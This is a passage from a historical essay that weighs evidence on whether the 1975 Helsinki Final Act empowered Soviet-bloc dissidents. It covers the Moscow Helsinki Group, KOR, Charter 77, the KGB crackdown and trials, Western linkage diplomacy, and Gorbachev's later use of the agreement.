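If the wording of the Final Act mattered, activists should have organised around particular clauses soon after its publication. Orlov's group did so within ten months. The initiative came from Moscow rather than a Western agency, as the boomerang pattern requires. The US Congress's monitoring commission also seems to owe something to Orlov. According to Alexeyeva, Congresswoman Millicent Fenwick met Orlov and two colleagues when American legislators visited after the signing, and proposed the commission on her return. The National Security Archive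 (2006) instead credits an appeal from the Moscow group in June 1976. Alexeyeva's version is more likely, because the group was then only a few weeks old and the commission was created that same month.

### How the group worked

The members began with the case of Mustafa Dzhemilev, a Crimean Tatar whom a Soviet court had recently sentenced. They argued that the sentence violated Principles VII and VIII, and answered the obvious objection that the trial was an internal Soviet affair. The rule against intervention, they wrote, protects the laws and customs of sovereign states, not "lawlessness disguised by falsification". Diplomats had left the conflict between Principles VI and VII unresolved in 1975, and less than a year later these private citizens were proposing their own way to resolve it.

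The Moscow Helsinki Group worked with two old typewriters, founding member Lyudmila Alexeyeva recalled in an article for the OSCE. The group made 35 copies of each report and sent them by registered post to Brezhnev and to the Moscow embassies of the other signatories. It also gave copies to foreign correspondents. Western radio stations then broadcast the news back into the Soviet Union, and their listeners learned where to take complaints.

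One visitor was Ivan Kareysha, a farm worker from the Vitebsk region whose collective farm had expelled him for complaining about local officials. Baptists, Adventists and Pentecostals came too. One of the group's earliest reports, which drew on a bulletin compiled by relatives of Baptist prisoners, described how officials took children from Baptist and Adventist families that gave them religious instruction. Alexeyeva says that millions of Soviet citizens learned of the practice from foreign radio, though she gives no source for the figure.

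The group prepared 26 documents for the Belgrade review meeting of 1977 and 138 for the Madrid meeting that opened in 1980. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Moscow Helsinki Group, 1976-1982* (2021) lists documents up to number 195, from September 1982. The group therefore averaged between two and three documents a month for more than six years, during which most of the authors went to prison or into exile.

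Activists elsewhere quickly copied the model. A Ukrainian Helsinki Group announced itself on 9 November 1976 and a Lithuanian one on 1 December, followed by groups in Georgia on 14 January 1977 and Armenia on 1 April. None was a branch of the Moscow group, and most of their members came from national movements. In Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia, they were the first associations of this kind to work openly. More specialised bodies appeared in Moscow, including a Christian committee for the rights of believers and a commission on the political abuse of psychiatry.

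Alexeyeva helped to found the Moscow group, so she had good reason to make it look important. But she published her chapter in 1984, when the movement seemed beaten, and she says plainly that the group had failed in its main purpose of moderating repression with Western help. Her account is therefore not shaped by hindsight, as memoirs written after 1989 are. It is good evidence of how the founders reasoned, but weaker evidence of how millions of newspaper readers felt.

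### Rights activism before Helsinki

Soviet dissidents had been demanding their rights for ten years when the Final Act was signed in 1975, and they were already organising openly and appealing abroad. From 1965, a few dozen people gathered in Pushkin Square in Moscow every Constitution Day, 5 December, and took off their hats in silence. The samizdat journal *A Chronicle of Current Events* began in 1968. In 1969 activists founded the Initiative Group for the Defence of Human Rights in the USSR, which addressed its first document to the UN.

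Benjamin Nathans's history of the Soviet dissidents, *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause* (2024), centers on this earlier phase. The dissidents' method was to make the state obey its own laws. In *From Leninism to Legalism*, an extract published by Literary Hub, Nathans notes that the Soviet constitution and criminal code were short and already legally binding, while Marxism-Leninism filled dozens of volumes. Grigorenko wrote to a fellow dissident that the constitution was bad and "doesn't suit us at all. But it suits the authorities even less."

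Nathans nevertheless thinks the change after 1975 was important. He told Berdy (2025), in *Benjamin Nathans' 'To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause' Shortlisted*, that the move from constitutional rights to international ones was "a game-changer strategically". He added that the dissidents were adapting to changed conditions in the world, and that the move did not begin as a new strategy within the movement.

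The Initiative Group's experience suggests what the Final Act changed. The group wrote to the UN constantly and, according to Alexeyeva, never received an answer. The Soviet Union had ratified the UN's human-rights treaties, but no international body had tried to find out whether it was observing them. The Final Act set a place and a year for 34 other governments to discuss that question.

The timing of protests also offers some evidence that the Final Act empowered dissidents. The National Security Archive describes the mid-1970s as a low point for Soviet dissent, and in October 1975 the KGB was reporting fewer protests. By the end of the year protests had picked up, and dissidents were using the Final Act as their main means of inviting foreign pressure. But activism may have grown partly because it was safer, since the authorities made unusually few arrests in 1975 and 1976 because they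 were worried about détente.

Whether the movement grew depends on the measure. In 1968 many people signed petitions against political trials. About as many signed protests over the arrests of Helsinki monitors in 1977 and 1978, but they came from different groups. Seventy per cent of the 1968 signatories were Muscovites, mostly liberal intellectuals, and threats to their jobs silenced nearly all of them. In 1977 and 1978 only 27% lived in Moscow, and most of the others were experienced activists from national, religious or human-rights circles in places where protest was more dangerous. On these figures the Final Act did not make the movement larger, but it may have helped make it broader and harder to intimidate.

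### Poland and the price of food

In late June 1976 Poland's prime minister, Piotr Jaroszewicz, announced a steep rise in food prices, including for meat, which was already scarce. Workers protested, most vigorously in Radom and Ursus, and fought with the police. The authorities harshly punished the protesters and some bystanders, according to Olaszek (2022). On 23 September fourteen people published an appeal announcing the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR, from its Polish initials). Their politics ranged from the socialist left to the right, according to the Archiwum Państwowe w Warszawie's *Komitet Obrony Robotników*.

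A year later, in *Oświadczenie Komitetu Obrony Robotników* (1977), the committee explained why it had formed. It had wanted to give the victims legal, financial and medical help, get them their jobs back, establish the full extent of the repression, have those responsible for torture punished, and obtain a parliamentary inquiry. Once the state met these demands, KOR would have no further reason to exist. These aims all concerned the events of one summer in Poland, and none depended on an international text.

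KOR's founders avoided the language of human rights with some audiences. *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, by Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, cites research by the historian Anna Delius that found KOR's intellectuals talked to workers about everyday problems in the workplace when trying to draw them into the opposition. Rights language was more useful when they had to reach several audiences at once, including the Western left and the communist elite.

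KOR also had Polish roots that predated Helsinki. After the government crushed student protests in 1968, left-wing Catholics and disillusioned reform communists began to look for shared values and found some in the ideas of human dignity and human rights. Their contacts from that period later helped to produce KOR.

Alexeyeva lists KOR among the groups outside the Soviet Union that were similar to her own. That similarity does not show that the Final Act produced KOR, which would very probably have formed without it. Helsinki's influence in Poland is easier to see after KOR's founding. Polish History's *To the Polish people* (2020) recounts that a second organisation, the Movement for Defence of Human and Citizen's Rights, formed on 25 March 1977 with rights in its name. The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The Right to Know* includes translations of two Polish appeals to the Belgrade meeting.

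### Words the governments had already supplied

Richardson-Little and colleagues argue that communist governments had been talking about human rights for years before the Final Act, and that citizens learned much of the vocabulary from those governments. This is a broader objection to the familiar account, in which human rights were a Western idea that entered the Soviet bloc through the Final Act.

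Communist governments were slow to adopt the language of human rights. Marx had dismissed human rights as a cover for bourgeois interests, and the Soviet bloc abstained when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. But by the 1960s legal theorists in Hungary, East Germany and the Soviet Union had rewritten the history of human rights to give socialism the leading role. The UN's International Year for Human Rights in 1968 prompted much more of this writing. Officials claimed that socialism guaranteed a superior set of rights, including political freedoms as well as rights to work and education.

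They did not intend citizens to assert these rights against the state. The legal scholar Inga Markovits, quoted by Richardson-Little and colleagues, described socialist rights as policy declarations that set public standards for desirable behaviour. Constitutions paired each right with a duty, so the right to work came with a duty to work. But over time people started to treat the declarations as promises. From the 1960s, Bulgaria's Communist Party promised that higher productivity would bring more social rights, and workers who saw no improvement used that promise against it.

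This weakens the argument that the Final Act taught dissidents to talk about rights, but it supports the mechanism behind Thomas's second premise. If Bulgarian workers could use a party slogan against the party, a government's insincere public words can give its citizens a claim against it, and a document signed by 35 heads of state could presumably do the same. The objection also does not explain the timing. Official rights talk had been common since the 1960s, but most of the monitoring groups appeared within a single year. Richardson-Little and colleagues accept that dissidents used the Final Act effectively to gain room for opposition.

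### Charter 77 and the binding treaties

Two UN human rights covenants are the most serious alternative to the Final Act as an explanation for the rise in activism after August 1975. They turned the Universal Declaration into treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Unlike the Declaration and the Final Act, they bind the states that ratify them. The Soviet bloc ratified them faster than the West did. Britain waited until 1976 and France until 1980, and the United States ratified only the civil and political covenant, in 1992. Both covenants were in force by the spring of 1976, just as the monitoring groups began to form.

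The Final Act very plausibly empowered dissidents in Czechoslovakia. Dissidents there secretly drafted Charter 77, a declaration on human rights, and issued it on 1 January 1977. Its spokesmen were the philosopher Jan Patočka, the playwright Václav Havel and Jiří Hájek, who had been foreign minister during the Prague Spring, the communist reform movement of 1968 that a Soviet invasion ended. According to *Socialism and Human Rights* (Skilling, 1978), the number of signatories grew from 240 at first to 617 by early March and 750 by June.

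Charter 77's legal argument would lose almost nothing without its references to Helsinki. Its opening sentence, which RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997) reproduces in English, refers to number 120 of the Czechoslovak Collection of Laws, dated 13 October 1976, where the government had printed the two UN human rights covenants. The covenants had come into force in the country on 23 March, and from that date, the drafters wrote, "our citizens have the right, and our state the duty, to abide by them". The Charter then goes through the violations one by one and cites eleven different articles of the covenants by number. It mentions Helsinki three times and quotes nothing from the Final Act.

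In their covering letter to the Czechoslovak parliament, Patočka, Havel and Hájek (1977) also relied first on the covenants, adding that the Final Act had "solemnly confirmed" them. In the English translation, the Final Act confirmed the covenants' "relevance", but the Czech word, *závaznost*, means binding force. The three men were therefore citing the Final Act, which was not legally binding, as proof that the covenants were.

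The philosopher Ladislav Hejdánek, who also signed, explained the timing six weeks later in *Letter to Friend No. 1* (Hejdánek 1977). He wrote that the publication of the Final Act had raised hopes, which faded once it became obvious that nothing would change at home. The trials of musicians from the rock group the Plastic People of the Universe then brought together, for the first time since 1969, people willing to protest, and their protests won some lighter sentences. The government had also ratified the covenants and printed them without publicity, and it seemed urgent to tell people that these were now Czechoslovak law. His last reason was the approaching Belgrade meeting, where the government would have to report on its record and citizens could say whether the report was true.

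An earlier appeal supports the same conclusion. On 8 November 1975 three prominent Czech dissidents called on the government to carry out the Final Act and the covenants. All three later signed Charter 77. The appeal's three signatures do not prove that nobody else would have signed, but something clearly changed over the next fourteen months. The Final Act was already in place in November 1975, so it can explain the change only through the Belgrade meeting. Skilling adds a reason unrelated to international agreements, which is that Charter 77 revived the aims of the Prague Spring. The Prague Spring had also begun in a January, and ten former members of the Communist Party's Central Committee signed the Charter.

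If the Czechoslovak government ratified the covenants because of the Final Act, the Final Act deserves some credit for the covenants' effects. Parliament approved them in November 1975, three months after the summit, and Hejdánek says that most people seemed to regard the whole process as a manoeuvre before Belgrade. But he is reporting public suspicion, not evidence from inside the government. Czechoslovakia had signed the covenants in 1968, and several of its allies ratified them before Helsinki.

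Moscow offers stronger evidence that the Final Act empowered dissidents. The Soviet Union was bound by the UN human rights covenants too, and Orlov announced the Moscow Helsinki Group only seven weeks after the covenant on civil and political rights came into force. Yet the group's founding declaration cites clauses of the Final Act and does not mention the covenants. The group also cited clauses of the Final Act in its arguments in the Dzhemilev case. Moscow activists chose to organise around the Final Act even though they thought the covenants were better texts.

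| Group | Announced | What prompted it | What its founders relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Helsinki Group | May 1976 | Publication of the Final Act; the coming review | The Final Act |
| KOR | September 1976 | Punishment of workers after price protests | Appeals to Polish society and authorities |
| Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Georgian and Armenian groups | November 1976 to April 1977 | The Moscow group's example; existing national movements | The Final Act |
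| Charter 77 | January 1977 | The musicians' trials; publication of the covenants; the coming review | The covenants, with the Final Act in support |

Publication at home may have influenced which text activists used more than legal force did. In Moscow, the government printed the Final Act in newspapers and the covenants where almost nobody would see them, and activists organised around the Final Act. In Prague, activists issued Charter 77 less than three months after the covenants appeared in the law gazette. Two cases prove little, and the Czechoslovak government had published the Final Act in 1975 without prompting a response on that scale. Still, they suggest that the duty to publish was one of the Final Act's most important provisions.

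Soviet officials did not emphasize the Final Act's legal status either. When the state news agency TASS attacked Orlov in May 1976, it accused him of casting doubt on Soviet sincerity in carrying out "the international obligations it has assumed". Officials could have said accurately that the Final Act imposed no legal obligations, but that would also have applied to the clauses on frontiers.

### How many people this involved

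Very few Soviet citizens joined the dissident movement, even in the years of the Helsinki groups. Nathans told Berdy that it probably had at most 2,000 core activists in a population of 250 million, or one person in 125,000. By June 1977, Charter 77 had about one signatory for every 20,000 Czechoslovaks. The figures are not strictly comparable, because signing takes less commitment than years of activism. But Nathans also says, in an interview with the Sakharov Foundation, that dissidents in Poland and Czechoslovakia were less isolated from the rest of society.

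Far more people knew of the Soviet dissidents than joined them. Correspondents and diplomats carried manuscripts out, and the BBC, Voice of America and Radio Liberty broadcast them back in Russian, according to the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick's review of Nathans's book in the London Review of Books. Many people who would never have called themselves dissidents became regular late-night listeners. Fitzpatrick, who knew Moscow in those years and disliked the dissidents at the time, thinks they had made little effort to reach this Soviet audience.

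That audience may not have remembered much. In a 2013 poll that Nathans cites, fewer than one in five Russians recognised any of the dissidents' names. But the poll came more than thirty years after the Moscow group dissolved, and many respondents would have been too young to hear the broadcasts, so it is better evidence of what Russians remembered in 2013 than of what people knew in 1977.

If the Final Act directly empowered anyone, it was a few thousand people at most. It could have weakened communist rule only if those people had influence far beyond their numbers or if foreign governments applied the pressure.

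### What the Final Act added

The Final Act's clearest contribution to the dissidents was a schedule of review meetings they could address. It supplied very little of their vocabulary and few of their grievances. Charter 77 explained that its name marked a year in which the Belgrade meeting was due to review the promises made at Helsinki. Polish activists wrote to the same meeting, as did Ukrainians, Lithuanians and religious believers in the Soviet Union. People who had never met, and who often distrusted each other's causes, were preparing evidence for the same occasion. Dissidents kept writing to the review meetings despite the disappointments of Belgrade. In November 1980 Havel and two fellow Charter signatories, Václav Benda and Jiří Dienstbier, wrote to the delegates in Madrid from a Czechoslovak prison, and their letter appears in the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Human Rights in Czechoslovakia*.

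Soviet dissidents had foreign sympathisers well before 1975. Fitzpatrick remembers a small group of protesters outside the Lenin Library in Moscow whose placards were written only in English, for the television cameras. But Western help had mostly gone to particular victims, as when writers and scientists campaigned for persecuted Soviet colleagues. Alexeyeva complained that Western governments showed no interest in whether the Soviet Union respected human rights in general. After Helsinki, activists could appeal to a foreign government on the grounds that it had signed an agreement the Soviet Union was breaking.

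The Final Act also gave activists a reason to form groups. Monitoring an agreement, unlike signing a petition, continues for as long as the agreement does, and somebody has to receive the complaints, check them and keep the originals. The Moscow group's first statement gave its members' names and addresses, so that a farm worker from Vitebsk could find them. Charter 77 is a partial exception. It declared that it was not an organisation and had no formal membership, but it had spokesmen and issued twelve numbered documents by the end of June 1977.

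Orlov had hoped to bring in Western governments as mediators, but Alexeyeva thought the more surprising result was an alliance among different movements inside the Soviet Union. Jewish activists who had been refused permission to emigrate joined an independent public group for the first time. The Moscow group put Baptists, Pentecostals and Adventists in touch with other Christians, and Russian Orthodox and Catholic believers issued their first joint statements on human rights. Each movement could find a provision in the Final Act that covered its own grievance.

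## Did foreign attention restrain repression?

Thomas's third premise, like Yuri Orlov's plan for the Moscow Helsinki Group, relies on allies abroad to keep up the pressure and tie it to something the government wants. The allies kept up the pressure, and until the early 1980s foreign attention influenced when the Soviet authorities put people on trial and helped get a few well-known prisoners out of the country. But it did not save the monitoring groups or stop the KGB from dismantling the movement.

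### From a Moscow apartment to the conference table

Orlov wanted the Americans to do more than pass on the group's documents. He told Richard Combs, a first secretary at the US embassy in Moscow, that the State Department should officially recognise the group and that Washington should use the group's information in its dealings with other governments, including at the Belgrade review meeting. Historians know of the conversation because the KGB described it to the Communist Party's Central Committee in *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group* (KGB 1976).

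In Washington, the US Helsinki Commission, which had members from both Congress and the executive branch, published the Soviet groups' papers in English. Its *Reports of Helsinki Accord Monitors in the Soviet Union* (1978) covers late 1976 to the summer of 1978. The Commission also held hearings, and its witnesses in June 1978 included Ramsey Clark, a former US attorney general who was acting as Orlov's American counsel. Another lawyer, Edward Bennett Williams, submitted a letter from the wife of Alexander Ginzburg, a founder of the Moscow group. She had written it to the KGB's prison administration fourteen months earlier. The published record, *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe 1978), includes the letter.

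Commission staff also joined the American delegation in Belgrade, where diplomats observed a taboo against publicly naming the country responsible for a particular abuse. On 18 October 1977 the head of the delegation, Arthur Goldberg, broke the taboo by reading out a complaint from the French Communist Party's newspaper that Czechoslovakia would not let the paper's reporters cover the trial of four Charter 77 supporters. Goldberg later raised the Moscow group, and the chief Soviet delegate threatened to walk out. Douglas Selvage's chapter in *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt*, edited by Peter and Wentker (2012), describes the episode. The Belgrade meeting closed in March 1978 with a short text that recorded little more than the signatories' disagreement and their plan to meet again. In Madrid, in 1983, they agreed on a substantial document with new Soviet concessions on human rights.

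After Belgrade, Goldberg argued that private Americans should have a monitoring group of their own, and helped to secure $400,000 for it from the Ford Foundation. Helsinki Watch began work in New York in 1978, with the publisher Robert Bernstein as chair and Jeri Laber as executive director. The money was supposed to last two years, until the end of the Madrid meeting. But Madrid dragged on and the organisation became permanent. Ten years later it became part of Human Rights Watch, according to Osnos and Cartner (2023), in *Would You Believe . . . The Helsinki Accords Changed the World?*

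According to Snyder's *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (2009), Helsinki Watch staff got their information from the monitoring groups' documents, testimony from recent emigrants and their own travels. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, by then the Moscow group's representative in the West, helped compile the reports. Private groups had no seat at the Belgrade or Madrid meetings, so Helsinki Watch kept people in the conference city to lobby Western and neutral diplomats.

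It also tried to make the monitors recognisable. In September 1979 Laber went to Moscow, ostensibly for the book fair, and photographed activists in Andrei Sakharov's apartment. *Life* magazine published the pictures, and the Soviet authorities refused her visas for years. On her trips elsewhere in Eastern Europe she gave her occupation as "housewife" and kept her notes in her coat pockets in case officials searched her suitcase.

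Sometimes the initiative came from New York, not from local activists as in the boomerang pattern. In Warsaw, also in September 1979, Laber suggested to members of KOR that they form a group to monitor the Final Act, and by her account they started organising at once. The Polish committee is therefore weak evidence that the Final Act itself moved Poles to organise, although KOR had already been active in opposition for three years.

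Publicity is also hard to treat as a sign of progress. Bernstein remarked in 1979 that nothing had done more to draw the world's attention to Soviet and Czechoslovak abuses than the persecution of the people monitoring them. If arrests drew that attention, an increase in it may mean only that more people were in prison.

### What Andropov told the leadership

In December 1975, five months before Orlov announced his group, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the Politburo that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents regardless of foreign opinion. International pressure had grown since Helsinki, and the French and Italian Communist parties had been criticising Soviet repression. Andropov counted 860 political prisoners and reported that the KGB had given 63,108 people "prophylactic" treatment, usually an official warning, between 1971 and 1974. He estimated that hundreds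 of thousands of hostile people remained in the country.

These figures come from a summary by the National Security Archive, which also holds the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official who later advised Gorbachev. Chernyaev thought the report was meant to justify the jailings to the Central Committee. If he was right, someone there presumably needed persuading. But the leaders had heard the argument about foreign opinion before the first monitoring group existed, and the KGB had advised them to accept the consequences.

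The warnings matter because they were much more common than imprisonment. A delegate in Belgrade could read out the name of a man in a labour camp, but would rarely hear of someone who had spent an hour in a KGB office and then gone quiet. The KGB already had this method, which foreigners would find hard to monitor, before the Final Act. Because the figures come from that earlier period, they are not evidence that officials switched to warnings to avoid foreign criticism.

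In his 15 November 1976 report to the Central Committee, Andropov treated the Moscow group as the latest of several attempts to create an opposition. He wrote that the KGB had already finished off or contained the earlier ones, from 1969, 1970 and 1973. He listed the members with their years of birth and ethnic origins, and labelled several "unemployed". He said their aim was to cast doubt on the sincerity of Soviet efforts to carry out the Final Act and so put pressure on the government, mainly over Basket III.

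Andropov and the prosecutor general, Roman Rudenko, followed this with *About Measures to End the Hostile Activity* (KGB 1977), dated 5 January. They wrote that the groups "inflict serious political damage on the Soviet state". By then, investigators had searched the homes of eight members, including a firefighter, a stained-glass artist and an electrician at a children's hospital. Andropov and Rudenko listed papers on their way to the West, as well as weapons, foreign currency and pornography, which could have helped prosecutors try the members as common criminals.

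On 20 January the two men proposed measures against Orlov, Ginzburg, the Ukrainian monitor Mykola Rudenko and the Lithuanian monitor Tomas Venclova. Their proposal, *On Measures for the Curtailment of the Criminal Activities* (Andropov and Rudenko, 1977), begins by blaming Western intelligence services. The Central Committee's Secretariat passed a resolution on the matter on 25 January, according to *How to halt Helsinki Groups* (Bukovsky Archive, 2018), a page in an online collection of Soviet documents.

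Jimmy Carter became president of the United States on the same day, promising to put more emphasis on human rights. Selvage argues that Moscow cracked down at the first signs of Carter's human rights campaign to show that Western pressure did not work. That may explain why the arrests came so soon after the inauguration, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Andropov had told the Central Committee in November that the KGB was already taking steps to put an end to the group.

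Communist officials worried about the text as well as the credits. Selvage found a series of KGB bulletins to allied secret police forces in the files of the Stasi, the KGB's East German counterpart. *Defining the Ideological 'Enemy'* (Selvage) reports that Western use of the provisions on human rights and human contacts was the bulletins' main theme from late 1975 until 1980. The KGB wrote them partly to keep its allies watchful, so it had reason to exaggerate. But it could have focused on other enemies, such as the American radio stations, Jewish organisations, nationalists and Russian émigrés that its earlier bulletins had concentrated on.

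But the Soviet leaders' worry did not lead to restraint. A government that thinks a text is dangerous has a motive to observe it and also a motive to jail the people quoting it, and in 1977 the Soviet leaders jailed them.

### The trials

The KGB arrested Ginzburg and Orlov in February 1977 and Anatoly Shcharansky in March. By June 1978, according to *Soviet Law Helsinki Monitors* (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe 1978), it had arrested twenty monitors and associates in five Soviet republics, and the government had stripped two others of their citizenship while they were abroad. The Commission put the groups' membership that year at more than 50, so they had lost about a third of their people in sixteen months.

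Some of the charges look like the embarrassed inventions that rhetorical entrapment would produce. Malva Landa, the founder who had joined the Moscow group with a reservation, faced trial for "negligence" over a fire in her apartment, as a press report in Papers Past's *Soviets stifle groups checking pact* describes. The reporter reckoned that her conviction would leave the group with four people. Orlov's case points the other way. Prosecutors charged him with anti-Soviet agitation, relied on his letters about human-rights abuses, and obtained seven years in a labour camp followed by five of internal exile. They do not seem to have been embarrassed at all. (In 1990 the Russian republic's supreme court annulled the verdict, partly because Orlov had been criticising breaches of international agreements.)

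The Soviet authorities waited to convict Orlov, Ginzburg and Shcharansky, probably because convicting them during the Belgrade meeting, which was about the agreement they were monitoring, would have been awkward. Soviet law allowed the authorities to hold a suspect for nine months during an investigation. That limit passed for all three men in November and December 1977, while the delegates were still meeting. *Suppress Helsinki Groups, 1977-8* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1978) records that relatives learned the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet had extended the detentions by six months through special decrees.

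The Soviet authorities kept delaying the trials after the Belgrade meeting ended. On 1 April 1978, more than three weeks later, the KGB and the prosecutors proposed holding back the trials until a politically suitable time, although the investigations were complete (memorandum in Bukovsky Archive, *Helsinki Groups & "spies"*, 2016). They therefore had another reason to wait, most likely the arms talks with Washington.

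The clearest evidence is the Politburo's discussion of 22 June 1978, excerpted in Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky's upcoming trial* (2018). Andropov said that Carter had spoken up for Shcharansky. "We cannot satisfy such a request", he said, then turned to the best time for the trial and suggested 10 July. In this discussion, foreign reactions affected at most the date of the trial.

Andropov also said that 520 people were in custody, 110 of them on charges with a political colouring. The Soviet prison population was far larger than 520, so he must have been counting some narrower group. His figures therefore can't be compared with the 860 of 1975 to show that repression had eased.

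Courts tried the monitors and other activists through the spring and summer. Amnesty International's *Chronicle No. 50* (1978), a translation of the dissidents' bulletin, covers cases against Georgians, a Lithuanian, a Ukrainian and several Jewish activists as well as the three best-known defendants.

Western governments protested loudly in 1978 but mostly did not make anything Moscow wanted depend on its conduct, and the Politburo seems to have judged correctly that they would not. After the July verdicts the British government advised the chairman of the National Coal Board to postpone a visit by the Soviet coal minister, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1978). The United States kept negotiating with the Soviet Union, and Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II agreement on strategic nuclear weapons in June 1979, less than a year after Shcharansky's trial.

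Fame did help some individuals. Ginzburg was convicted in 1978, but Moscow then exchanged him and four other prisoners for two Soviet spies, and in July 1979 he spoke at a Helsinki Watch ceremony in New York. During the ceremony the organisers telephoned Yelena Bonner in Moscow, but someone cut the line after a few words.

### The end of open dissent

Repression continued after the trials. The authorities exiled Sakharov and Bonner from Moscow and harassed every member of the Moscow group, which disbanded in September 1982. Three years later the CIA sent the White House an assessment of the previous decade, describing the KGB's new and more sophisticated methods and its encouragement of emigration. The analysts concluded that "open human rights activity and nationalist dissent have been effectively repressed".

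This is the strongest evidence against a quick Helsinki effect. Ten years after the signing, the group that had taken the Final Act most seriously no longer existed, and American analysts thought the KGB had won. They were assessing open activity, so their conclusion doesn't rule out changes in private opinion or within the party. But Thomas's argument requires monitors to survive long enough for their allies to help them, and the monitors in Moscow did not survive that long.

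Foreign attention may have mattered most before the arrests. The KGB watched the Moscow group for about seven months before it searched any homes and almost nine before it arrested Orlov. If worry about détente explains the delay, foreign attention gave activists in other republics time to form groups that might never have existed had the KGB arrested Orlov in May 1976.

### Words or linkage?

Selvage has argued that the communist governments were less free than this record suggests. *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025) summarises his 2019 chapter, which is based on the files of the Soviet bloc's security services. By 1980–82 the security services had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc, in Poland through martial law. But they could not stop the dissidents' supporters abroad from lobbying, and their governments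 still needed Western economic help and arms agreements. In Selvage's view, the governments therefore had to bargain with those supporters even after defeating the dissidents at home, a result he calls "transformation by linkage".

The finding is plausible, but it concerns a long-run limit on what the regimes could achieve and does not show that a Western loan kept any particular person out of prison. Selvage's own account of the diplomacy also shows linkage working in Moscow's favour.

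In March 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to Moscow to discuss strategic weapons. According to Chernyaev's diary, Brezhnev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, kept interrupting to complain about American interference over human rights. Gromyko then publicly linked the two subjects. Carter retreated, leaving a second letter from Sakharov unanswered and not meeting Shcharansky's wife. In August his senior officials agreed that he and Vance should avoid public criticism until the Belgrade meeting. Gromyko felt able to tell Carter that Shcharansky was "some microscopic dot on the landscape", though Carter replied that he did not consider the case minor.

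Even Goldberg's bluntness in Belgrade was partly meant to help arms control. He told the head of the West German delegation that human rights had practically disappeared from direct talks between Washington and Moscow, and that being hard on the Soviets in Belgrade could help win votes in Congress for an arms agreement. Compared with that agreement, he said, Belgrade was "meaningless". Andropov had understood these priorities by late October 1977, and reported to the Central Committee that the Americans wanted to avoid outright confrontation with the Soviet Union and would concentrate their criticism on Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

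West Germany had its own reasons for keeping quiet. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt told Vance in March 1977 that his country had taken in 80,000 resettlers, people of German origin from the East, since Helsinki, and that he would not endanger this by quarrelling with Brezhnev. Schmidt was defending his policy, and we can't tell from the figure how many resettlers would have been allowed out without the Final Act. But they outnumbered the members of all the Soviet monitoring groups combined by more than a thousand to one. The agreement, or the bargaining around it, may have made more practical difference to them than to the dissidents.

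Moscow's offers in return for quiet are the best evidence that the wording mattered. In Belgrade, Soviet delegates privately told their Western colleagues to expect some unilateral steps. Moscow might cut the passport fee from about 300 roubles to 200, set a deadline for deciding emigration applications, and triple the number of Western newspaper titles on sale. Basket III covers all three subjects. The delegates would not put any of this in the final document because they did not want to appear to give in to American pressure. They also gave different delegations different versions, so these may have been hints more than promises.

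At Madrid, Moscow needed the other signatories to agree to a European disarmament conference, which it hoped would help prevent NATO from stationing new American missiles in Western Europe. It made early concessions on Basket III to please the West Europeans, but refused to make any on human rights until 1983, as the missiles' deployment date approached. Selvage therefore thinks the nuclear balance explains why Madrid produced a substantial text and Belgrade did not. The Final Act's wording on human rights was the same at both meetings.

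That comparison favours linkage, but linkage requires a specific demand. In the Jackson–Vanik amendment, the United States had set its own condition. The Final Act gave Western governments a longer list of demands that Moscow had already agreed to, and the review meetings gave them regular occasions to present it. The text seems to have shaped what they asked for, but their success depended on credits and missiles. At Madrid they obtained mostly further written commitments.

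When the Madrid meeting closed in September 1983, the Moscow group had been gone for a year, but Helsinki Watch could still monitor the new promises. In August 1985 it published a report on what had happened to the Soviet monitors. The cover paired a photograph of Orlov smiling in 1977, before his arrest, with one of him looking weary in exile seven years later. He left for the United States in 1986 under a deal that also settled a spy scandal before a summit.

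## Did it help to end Soviet rule, and did the effect last?

Thomas's fourth premise is that either repression became more damaging to the governments that used it, or their leaders adopted the language of Helsinki. That damage had not stopped the KGB from dismantling the Soviet monitoring groups. But when Yuri Orlov left for the United States in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for a year and a half and was starting to use that language. The Final Act probably affected how communist rule ended. It had much less influence on whether that rule ended, and in Russia the gains did not last.

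### Gorbachev takes up the text

Much of the evidence comes from Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018), a history of the agreement based on archives in eight countries. H-Diplo, an online network of diplomatic historians, published a roundtable on the book in January 2020, with a reply by Morgan. Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020) reprints the roundtable.

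According to Morgan, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Basket III obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming Western radio. He ordered the army to follow the CSCE's rules on military openness, although the chief of the general staff objected. When a CSCE meeting on human contacts ended without agreement, he relaxed Soviet travel restrictions anyway. He also freed hundreds of political prisoners and argued to conservative colleagues that a real détente required it.

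Gorbachev made the remark about jamming to his own colleagues, so it is better evidence than his Nobel lecture of June 1991, in which he said the ideas of the Final Act were turning into "real policies".

The remark still doesn't show that the Final Act persuaded Gorbachev. Morgan thinks Gorbachev adopted most of it because it fitted ideas he already had, because complying was easier than resisting, and "perhaps" because its vision of Europe convinced him. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, quoted in a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, makes a simpler suggestion, that Gorbachev could say his reforms merely carried out what the Soviet Union had already signed.

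Even if that was his only motive, the text was useful to him, because a Politburo member who wanted to keep jamming foreign radio had to argue against an agreement that Brezhnev had signed and whose ten principles the Soviet leadership had copied into the 1977 constitution. This was a form of rhetorical entrapment in which earlier Soviet commitments constrained the hardliners under Gorbachev rather than Gorbachev himself.

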